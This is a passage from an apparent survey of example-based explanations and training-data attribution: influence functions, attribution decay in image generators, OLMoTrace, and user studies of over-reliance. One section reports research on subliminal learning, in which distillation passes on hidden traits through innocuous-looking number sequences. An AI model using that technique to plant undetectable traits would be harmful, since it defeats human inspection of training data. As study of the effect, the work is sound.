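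*Representer points* split the output itself into contributions from training instances. Suppose the network's last layer has weights w, its embedding of x is h(x), and training adds a penalty of λ‖w‖² to the average loss. At the minimum, the pull of the penalty must balance the pull of the data, so w is a weighted sum of the training embeddings. The output w · h(x) then becomes

Σ αᵢ h(xᵢ) · h(x), with αᵢ = −(slope of the loss on instance i) / (2λn)

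The slope is with respect to the network's output for instance i. A training instance contributes a lot if the network fitted it badly and its embedding resembles the input's. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found these values much faster to compute than influence functions.

The contributions add up exactly, as a random forest's weights do, but they don't predict the effect of removing a training example, since retraining would change the embeddings and the other weights too. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) lists the reliance on the last layer as the method's main drawback.

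### Are the estimates fragile?

Koh and Liang's small network had far fewer parameters than the networks people normally use. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested larger ones in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For one test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, removed each in turn, and continued training from the existing parameters for another 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and measured effects for the test image with the highest loss. Weight decay is a penalty on large parameters.

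| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The estimates generally got worse in deeper networks. Weight decay usually improved them, but it made them worse for two networks on CIFAR-10. For the small network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. Testing only the top 40 images can't reveal an influential image that the estimates missed.

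On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15. But the measured effects were also unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argue that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They define a target called the *proximal Bregman response function*. It starts from the trained model and looks for the parameters that minimise

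(average mismatch with the current outputs on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on the removed instance) + (λ/2) × (distance from the current parameters)²

Minimising this makes the model fit one instance worse while changing little else. Retraining has no such restriction. It can start from different random parameters, end with quite different ones, and keep improving on instances that the first run had not finished learning.

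The values 1, 2, 3 and 10 show how the two questions can have different answers. With λ = 0, the target for removing 10 is −2, the same as retraining. With λ = 1, the target is −0.86, and the matching shortcut, which adds λ to H, gives −0.75. The shortcut is then a fair estimate of the target but a poor estimate of retraining, which still gives −2. Practitioners often add such a λ because the Hessian of a deep network may not be invertible without it.

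Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training instances, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three measured ones. These are the correlations on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained model | Bae and colleagues' target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
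| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 removals, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction, so most of the retraining figures are indistinguishable from zero. The match with the target is clearly real, though weaker for ranking, where LeNet's correlation drops to 0.52.

The two papers largely agree that in deep networks, the estimates often fail to predict what retraining would do. Whether this makes the estimates wrong depends on how they are used. A developer looking for mislabelled images can use Bae and colleagues' target, since it also identifies these. But a bank that tells an applicant "without these customers, you would have got the loan" is making a claim about retraining, which a good fit to another target doesn't support.

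### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Later work has largely adopted the new target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used it for language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which estimates the influence of groups, judges its results against this target instead of the original training objective. High accuracy in a recent paper may therefore mean agreement with the new target, so readers need to check which target the paper used. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still concludes that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

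Researchers who do retrain tend to remove many instances at once. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* studies a harmful behaviour that the language model OLMo 2 developed during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To compare attribution methods, it takes the 30,000 pairs that each method ranks highest, either deletes them or swaps the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, and repeats that stage of training. This is a good test of whether a method finds data worth removing, but it can't show that any particular pair mattered.

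No method from these years has a strong record at predicting the effect of removing one instance from a large network.

### Attribution decay in image generators

A generated image may often have no single influential training instance. Dai and Gifford (2026) studied diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*), they measure how much a generated picture could change if the training data had lacked any one image, person or artist. The largest such change is the picture's *counterfactual radius*.

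Retraining a generator each time a training image is removed would take far too much computation. One approach instead builds the generator from several components, each trained on a different part of the data, and averages their outputs. With four components, for example, each training image could get a different four-digit code with two 1s, which allows six codes. An image with the code 1100 is used to train only components 1 and 2. Switching those off leaves a model that was not trained on that image, while every other image still has at least one active component that was trained on it. Twenty components with ten 1s per code would be enough for 184,756 images.

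Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these generators on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections. The average radius was smaller for generators trained on more images, whether they compared pixels or used a network that compares content. They call this *attribution decay*. It also appeared when they removed all pictures of one person or all works by one artist.

The radius might shrink as the dataset grows simply because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To rule this out, they divided the handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, which kept the removed share constant, but the radius still shrank.

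Switching off components also discards some of what the generator learned from other images, so a measured change may not be due to the removal alone. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the experiment with ordinary retraining, using 1,282 separate models. The radius again shrank as the training set grew from 256 to 1,024 digits. This supports the main finding, though at a much smaller scale.

The word "often" in the title needs care. In the one test where an exact match was possible, with digits made of purely black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images (0.4%) stayed identical whatever Dai and Gifford removed. For the rest, they claim that the changes become small, and what counts as small enough is a matter of judgement.

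The experiment also shows that similarity can be a misleading guide to which training images influenced an output. For one picture from a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, the nearest training image was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*. Without any of Jones's work in its training data, the generator produced almost the same picture. For a generator trained on only 1,336 artworks, removing the work of the artist who made the nearest painting changed the result considerably. Attributing a picture to its nearest training image was wrong more often for generators with larger training sets.

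In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Dai argues that if removing a piece of data leaves the output unchanged, "then that piece of data didn't affect the output". The two identical bank customers are a counterexample, because removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged even though it depends entirely on the pair. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because large datasets contain the same information many times over. If so, a thousand landscape painters could jointly shape a picture even though removing any one painter's work wouldn't change it. The study does not rule this out, since it covers only removals of one unit at a time.

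It also doesn't rule out tracing some outputs to training examples. Dai and Gifford cite earlier work in which generators trained on about a billion images still produced near copies of training images, roughly once in a million outputs. Whether language models show the same decay is an open question.

### Scoring regions of a text collection

Averaging over many similar documents may reveal a pattern even when the effect of each document is too small or too noisy to measure. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, presented at the COLM conference, using OLMo3-7B, a language model with public training data. They sorted web documents into 576 regions, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each, 5.68 million in total. They compared each document's gradient with the gradients of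 questions from four tests, then averaged the scores within each region.

The regions' scores for SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, were only weakly correlated (0.06 to 0.22) with their scores for the other three tests. Scores for those three, which covered scientific reasoning and knowledge of science and social science, correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The highest-scoring region for SocialIQA, literature in the format of customer support, was 16 standard deviations above the average for that test but below average for the others.

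To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues used *unlearning*, which adjusts a trained model so that it loses what it learned from chosen documents. According to the first version of the paper, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, they compared unlearning a topic's highest-scoring documents with unlearning random documents from the same topic. The table shows the median extra loss of accuracy from targeting the high scorers, over 72 comparisons per test:

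| Test | Extra loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge (scientific reasoning) | −0.26 |

The SocialIQA result is strong evidence that the scores identify documents that matter for that test. The two knowledge tests show little or no effect, and for ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage than unlearning the selected ones. Unlearning therefore gives little support to the scores for three of the four tests. The comparison was by topic, so it doesn't directly test the odd region of literary customer support. Some regions contain very few documents, so a sample from this one is worth reading before drawing conclusions from its score.

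### Traits spread thinly over training data

*Distillation* trains a student model on text written by a teacher model, and it can pass on a trait that no single text displays. In an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher told to prefer owls wrote sequences of whole numbers, and a student trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too.

*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) scores how strongly each sequence favours the trait. The average over the data is positive, but individual scores vary. A made-up case shows why a search for one influential example would fail here. If 10,000 sequences each shift the student's preference towards the trait by 0.005 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the effects add up, the total shift is 50 points, give or take about 5. But about 46% of the sequences shift the preference away from the trait, and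 removing any one sequence has no visible effect.

The scores are still useful for choosing data in bulk. When the researchers repeatedly replaced training data with sequences that scored highly for the current student, the trait became stronger than with random replacements in all six combinations of model and trait. Someone reading the sequences would find nothing about owls, and the numbers' influence depends on which model trains on them. The trait passed much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one.

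*Open distillation of hereditary traits* describes a simple way to study the same kind of transfer with traits a teacher model already has, such as a Gemma 3 model's tendency to express negative emotion.

### Matching an output to training text

Some tools search the training data for text that matches a model's output, without estimating which examples influenced it. The best known is OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), which traces the outputs of OLMo models to training data of trillions of *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. It finds the longest stretches of an output that occur word for word in the training data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents by how much their wording overlaps with the output.

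OLMoTrace searches for exact matches, so small edits can make it fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. Each new name splits a match in two, and the shorter pieces occur in many programs. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did.

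A matching document also may not have influenced the output. If a sentence occurs in 500 documents, removing the one OLMoTrace shows would probably change nothing. A document can also influence an answer without sharing a phrase with it, as the number sequences did. OLMoTrace's search uses only the output and the training data, so it would return the same documents if a person typed the same sentence.

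A long match can still be informative, because two writers are unlikely to produce the same 50 unusual words independently. Such a match suggests that the model memorised the passage from some copy in the data. A match on a common phrase such as "the results of the study" shows only that the phrase is common. Printing the length of each match and the number of documents that contain it would let a reader distinguish these cases.

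## Testing whether examples help people

A method can pick the right examples without helping people understand the model or data. Tests such as model randomisation and retraining don't involve human readers, so they can't show whether people notice the length of a matching passage or draw the right conclusion from three similar customers. Testing that requires an experiment in which people use the examples to do a task and the experimenter can check whether they did it correctly.

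The record of explanations in general is a good reason to test whether examples help people. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with help from AI. About half of the studies gave people explanations, which did not significantly improve their decisions.

### Choosing the task

| What people do | What a high score shows | Examples it suits |
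|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output for a new instance | They know how the model behaves | Similar, counterfactual and semi-factual examples; prototypes for each predicted class |
| Judge whether an output is correct | They can catch the model's errors | Similar examples, especially with their true outcomes |
| Make a decision with the model's help | They decide well with this kind of help | Similar and contrasting examples |
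| Sort new instances into groups | They have learned what the groups look like | Prototypes and criticisms chosen from the data alone |

Predicting a model's output and making a good decision can require opposite answers. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses loans to everyone under 25. Someone predicting its output for a 23-year-old with a good record should answer "refuse", but a loan officer deciding on the same application should overrule the model.

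Examples of typical customers may teach a new analyst a lot about the bank's records without helping her predict the model's output, so a low score on that task wouldn't show that the examples were unhelpful. People may also score well on a decision task without understanding the model, by copying an answer from the screen, as they could with Comparables XAI.

Experimenters sometimes only ask people whether the examples seem similar. For instance, one study used listeners to validate a search through the 5 million audio clips that trained VampNet, a music generator. This is a sensible check on the distance measure, but listeners can agree that two clips sound alike without knowing whether one influenced the other.

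### Controls and measurements

To test whether seeing similar past customers helps its loan officers, a bank could randomly divide the officers into three groups. All three would see the application and the model's prediction. The first would see nothing else, the second would also see the three most similar past customers, and the third would also see three past customers chosen at random and shown in the same format.

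Comparing the similar-customers group with the prediction-only group measures the effect of showing examples at all, and comparing it with the random-customers group measures the effect of choosing them well. If the similar customers all share the predicted outcome, the random customers should too. Otherwise these two groups would also differ in how strongly the examples seem to support the prediction.

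The bank might add a group that works without the model, to see whether the model is worth having. It would still need the prediction-only group, because comparing people who see examples with people who work without the model mixes the effect of the examples with the effect of the prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared six kinds of explanation, including past cases, in a study of 286 people that also had a condition with no explanation.

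Each kind of example also needs its own group of participants, because pooling them would hide any difference between the kinds. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested two kinds with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a network tries to recognise it. Roughly, "normative" examples show what the intended object usually looks like, and "comparative" examples show what else the drawing resembled.

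Studies need to measure both accuracy and time, since examples that raise accuracy slightly but double the time may not be worth showing. Liking and trust are separate outcomes from performance. Jin and colleagues interviewed 32 people without technical training about several forms of explanation, including examples. Such interviews help with designing a screen, but people won't necessarily perform better with the form they ask for. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, measured how often participants used the system's predictions separately from how much they trusted the system.

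### The MMD-critic pilot

The MMD-critic paper's evidence that criticisms help people comes from a pilot with four participants. Kim and colleagues showed them a picture of an animal next to six groups of pictures, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group the new picture belonged to. Random guessing would be right one time in six. Each participant answered 21 questions, the first three for practice.

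The groups appeared in four forms. One form had 100 pictures per species. The others showed prototypes alone, prototypes with criticisms, or a random sample, and these three used the same number of pictures as one another. The paper's results, which Jitkrittum reproduces in his slides, were as follows:

| What the groups contained | Correct | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
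| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 | 1.37 |
| Prototypes alone | 75% | 41 | 1.04 |
| All images | 56% | 33 | 1.86 |
| Random sample | 55% | 38 | 1.31 |

The design is good, with random examples as a control and every participant seeing all four forms in an order meant to cancel out the effect of practice. But four people are far too few to establish what the table seems to show. If the standard deviations describe differences between people, the standard errors are half as large, which is 10 points for prototypes with criticisms and 20 for prototypes alone. The advantage from adding criticisms is only 12.5 points. Even if all four participants had done better with criticisms, that would happen by chance one time in 16 if criticisms made no difference.

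The 32.5-point gap between prototypes with criticisms and a random sample is more promising, but its standard error is about 21 points if the two scores vary independently. So the pilot doesn't firmly establish this difference either.

Participants also took about a third longer per question when they saw criticisms as well as prototypes than when they saw prototypes alone, and they gave slightly fewer correct answers per minute (0.64 against 0.72). One participant said that criticisms made it easier to find the defining features of a group among the prototypes, which is what criticisms are meant to do.

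A pilot like this is useful for planning a proper study. Suppose the difference between two forms varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 40 points. The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12.5 points is then about

(2.8 × 40 / 12.5)² ≈ 80

Asking each person more questions would reduce that number somewhat. Jitkrittum raised the tiny sample as an issue in 2017, and Kim and colleagues wrote that they planned to run a larger study. Anyone who quotes the 87.5% should also give the number of participants.

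### Comparisons with feature scores

In a test with 42 crowd workers, prototypes helped people predict a model's output slightly better than SHAP did. The model, a collection of decision trees, classified vehicles as fuel-efficient or not. Some workers saw prototypes chosen with a distance based on the trees, and the others saw SHAP plots with guidelines for reading them. The prototype group predicted the model's output correctly 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the SHAP group. Both groups felt about equally confident.

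Each person answered 13 questions, two of which checked attention and ability, so the difference is less than one vehicle per person. The p-value of 0.035 comes from a one-sided test for an advantage of prototypes, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The study also had no group without an explanation, and people who know that small engines tend to use less fuel might have scored about as well without one.

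Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, ran a larger comparison, with 320 members of the public. Each participant saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, and said whether the label was correct. Some participants also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. Others saw a heatmap, which colours parts of the photograph. Two of the heatmap methods, GradCAM and Extremal Perturbation, used the network to find the parts that mattered most to the label. The third, included as a placebo, marked the most prominent object without using the network.

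Before each question, everyone also saw three random training images from the predicted class. The control group therefore already had examples, so the experiment measured the added effect of showing the nearest ones.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday objects and animals (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Placebo heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
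| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People shown the nearest images did significantly better on ImageNet than people shown GradCAM or the placebo, but they did significantly worse on dog breeds than people shown no explanation.

The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary mistakes on another third. The rest were adversarial images, which Nguyen and colleagues had altered very slightly so that the network would mislabel them. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have been right about 67% of the time, better than any group did on dogs.

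On unaltered dog photographs, the nearest images helped. With correct and incorrect labels in their usual proportions, people shown the nearest images were right 82.9% of the time. A rule that accepted any label above a fixed confidence threshold was right 81.1% of the time, and all the other groups did worse than the rule. The harm in the table therefore came from the adversarial photographs, where the examples tended to make people agree with a wrong label.

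Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.0%. This agrees with the larger study but adds little to it because so few people took part. The scoring was also imperfect, since about 63% of the medium-difficulty ImageNet photographs that people with nearest images misjudged had debatable "correct" labels.

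### Comparisons on tables and text

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues studied 26 people, most with graduate degrees and machine learning experience. Half used a table row describing a person to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. The other half read a short biography and guessed which of five professions the person had.

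Everyone first decided 16 cases alone, then decided the same cases again with a model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases the explanation was a set of LIME feature scores, and for the other eight it was the two nearest training instances. Each neighbour came with both the model's prediction for it and the true answer. Splitting the decisions by whether the model was right gives these accuracies:

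| Task | Help | Model right | Model wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 73% | 41% | 61% |
| Income | Prediction and feature scores | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Income | Prediction and examples | 91% | 38% | 71% |
| Profession | None | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Profession | Prediction and feature scores | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| Profession | Prediction and examples | 85% | 49% | 71% |

When the model was wrong, people did much worse with feature scores than they had done alone. With examples, they did about as well as alone when the model was wrong, and better when it was right. Chen and colleagues stress that the study is exploratory. The overall improvement with examples over working alone had a p-value of 0.07 for incomes and 0.04 for professions.

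The 71% is also higher than the model's own 62.5% on these cases, a result that researchers call *complementary performance*. It depends heavily on the choice of cases, because Chen and colleagues deliberately included more errors than the models normally make. On ordinary data, the income model is right 80.8% of the time and the profession model 75.4%. If people behaved in the same way on that mix, their accuracy with examples would be

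income: 0.808 × 91% + 0.192 × 38% = 81%

profession: 0.754 × 85% + 0.246 × 49% = 76%

That is about what each model achieves by itself. The advantage over feature scores would remain, since the same calculation gives 73% for feature scores on both tasks. The study can't show how much of the gain came from the examples and how much from the predictions, because nobody saw a prediction without an explanation.

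People's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. Eleven participants preferred feature scores, ten preferred examples and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred feature scores had performed better with examples. Participants who liked feature scores often said the scores were quicker to take in.

### Convincing examples and wrong outputs

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, or leaving a decision to the model when that is inappropriate. *Under-reliance* means rejecting good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures them separately, which is necessary because overall accuracy combines both errors.

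Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. With predictions alone, loan officers accept 85% of its correct outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. With similar customers beside each prediction, they accept 95% and 75%. Their accuracy is then

predictions alone: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%

with examples: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%

The examples appear to help, although the officers now catch half as many errors. If the model were right only half the time and the officers behaved the same way, the examples would lower their accuracy from 67.5% to 60%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs is a better measure of whether people can tell them apart, and it shrank from 35 percentage points to 20.

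An experiment on insulin doses found this kind of persuasion. A system advised 45 participants on whether an imaginary patient with type 1 diabetes needed a higher or lower dose than usual, based on factors such as planned exercise and hours of sleep. Participants received the advice with a rule, an example, or no explanation. The advice was correct two thirds of the time, and participants had seen while practising with feedback that the system could be wrong.

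People who saw examples followed the advice significantly more often than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.001), and so did people who saw rules (p = 0.049). Neither type of explanation significantly changed the number of correct decisions, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

A companion experiment tested whether 45 other people understood the system. Rules helped them identify which factor had decided the advice, but examples did not. This is unsurprising because the system worked by rules, such as recommending a lower dose if the patient planned more than 17 minutes of exercise. The rule includes that threshold, whereas a person shown an example has to infer it from one situation. Neither form significantly improved people's predictions of the system's advice in new situations. People's ratings of their own understanding had practically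 no correlation with how well they predicted the advice (−0.007).

Examples can also make people judge an error less harshly, even when they have noticed it. In user studies where a network misread handwritten digits, people who saw the nearest training images still recognised the mistakes but rated them as more correct, perhaps because the images made the mistakes understandable.

### Which examples expose an error

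Chen and colleagues' results seem to be an exception, since examples left accuracy on the model's errors nearly unchanged. But that average combines cases in which the examples helped with cases in which they did harm. Their counts for both tasks together, for the 78 decisions in which the model was wrong and people saw examples, are:

| The model's record on the two neighbours | Decisions | Correct when working alone | Correct with examples |
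|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| Wrong on one | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Right on both | 33 | 13 | 9 |

People noticed and mostly overruled the model's wrong prediction when it had also been wrong about both neighbours. But if it had been right about at least one of them, they gave up correct answers they had reached alone. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because seeing the model handle two similar people correctly gives someone some reason to trust it on the third.

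Two wrong neighbours were a reliable warning in this study that the model was wrong. They never appeared in the 130 decisions where the model was right. But they appeared in fewer than a third of its errors, so a person who relied on this warning alone would miss most of them.

For the warning to work, the interface must also show each neighbour's true outcome next to the model's prediction. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why an earlier study by Wang and Yin found no evidence that examples improved decisions more than feature scores did. Wang and Yin showed only examples the model classified correctly, so every neighbour looked reassuring.

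Neighbours drawn only from the predicted class have a similar weakness. They all carry the label the person is supposed to check, so the person can spot an error only if the neighbours look wrong. *PCNN* (2023) directly tests an alternative. People accept or reject a label after seeing five training images, either all from the predicted class or one from each of several likely classes. Both conditions show the same number of images and hide the model's confidence, so neither factor can explain a difference in the results.

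Other proposals change how people use the examples. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues let health professionals explore examples while learning to use a system, to try to reduce their reliance on its wrong outputs. Chen and colleagues also describe earlier work that made people slow down and think before accepting advice. This improved their reliance on the system, but they liked the experience less, which is another reason not to judge a design by how people rate it.

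An experiment can detect over-reliance only if it includes enough wrong outputs and the experimenters know which ones are wrong. Some of the wrong outputs should come with examples that seem to support them, because people need the most help in those cases. Experimenters should report acceptance rates separately for correct and wrong outputs, alongside the rates for a group that saw only the predictions. These tests usually contain more errors than normal use, so experimenters should also report what the rates imply when the model is as accurate as it normally is.

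### How much an explanation could add

Examples can fail to improve decisions because the examples are poor, because people ignore them, or because the decisions have little room to improve. Guo and colleagues offer a way to separate these causes by comparing people's scores with those of an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each outcome occurs for each kind of case and always makes the best choice.

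For a bank, the comparison might look like this (the numbers are made up):

| Information used | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None, always choosing the commoner outcome | 60% |
| The loan officers' unaided decisions, used as well as possible | 75% |
| The whole application, used as well as possible | 80% |

The application contains enough information to raise accuracy by 20 points, but the officers' own judgement already captures 15 of them. An explanation that raised their accuracy by 2 points would look weak compared with the full 20, but it would be a respectable share of the 5 points left to gain.

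Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation never helps the ideal reasoner, who already has the application. A program computes the explanation from the application and the model's prediction, so it adds no information to them. For examples, this result depends on the ideal reasoner already knowing the whole pattern of past outcomes. A real loan officer doesn't, so she may well learn something from the outcomes of three earlier customers. Guo and colleagues accept that explanations can help people like her, so they also measure how explanations affect actual decisions.

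They applied the method to an earlier experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The explanations were the two nearest reviews, a LIME heatmap of the words, or a heatmap that highlighted words at random. These are the gains in accuracy compared with having no explanation:

| Explanation | Gain, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LIME heatmap | 10 | 7 to 13 |
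| Two nearest reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Random heatmap | 7 | 3 to 10 |

Examples raised people's scores by 8 points, but random highlighting, which carries no information about a review, raised them almost as much. One plausible reason is that anything resembling an explanation made people more willing to follow the model, which would raise their scores if the model was the better judge. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews unaided, so they had a lot to gain from following it. A group shown two random reviews would have shown how much the choice of reviews contributed.

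The examples did contain usable information. Guo and colleagues estimate that an ideal reasoner who saw only the nearest reviews, or only the LIME heatmap, could have achieved 40% to 50% of the largest possible gain. So part of the problem is probably that people can't extract this information, and better presentation or some training might help.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. None of its explanations used examples, and their effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. These small effects were predictable because most of the explanations contained almost nothing that people had missed when judging on their own. A researcher can check for this before building any explanations by having a few people do the task without them.

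### Images, text and tables

The results don't show that examples work for images and not for tables, even though a person can compare pictures at a glance. The largest difference within a single study was between two sets of photographs, and Chen and colleagues found that overall accuracy with examples was nearly the same for table rows as for biographies.

A better explanation for the difference between photographs is that examples help when people can see the distinction that matters. In one case from Nguyen and colleagues, the network labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so the mistake was easy to see. When the network confused two breeds of dog, the nearest images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. A dog breeder might have been able to tell them apart, but most people couldn't,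 and they took the likeness as a reason to agree with the network.

Text gives people more to learn from an example than a short table does. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study noticed that a biography and its neighbour mentioned the same organisation, worked out that it had to do with teaching, and changed their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher". A row with nine columns offers fewer such discoveries, because the reader already knows what the columns are. The reader mainly has to decide which differences matter, and participants disagreed about this. People can also miss the relevant similarity between texts, as with deceptive reviews, where they don't know what to look for.

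There is only weak evidence that people who know little about a task benefit most from examples. Chen and colleagues suggest this because the five participants with the lowest unaided scores improved from 43.8% to 52.5% with examples, but people chosen for low scores tend to do better the next time even without help. With the dog photographs, a lack of knowledge made the examples misleading, which suggests the opposite.

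The studies also differ in much more than their data. Nguyen and colleagues took neighbours only from the predicted class, Chen and colleagues printed the model's record on each neighbour, and the insulin system followed simple rules that an example could only partly reveal. To isolate the effect of data type, an experimenter would have to keep the selection rule, the printed labels and the model's accuracy the same. This is possible for some material, such as used cars. The same car can be shown as a photograph, a written advertisement or a row of specifications, with the same three similar cars beside it each time.
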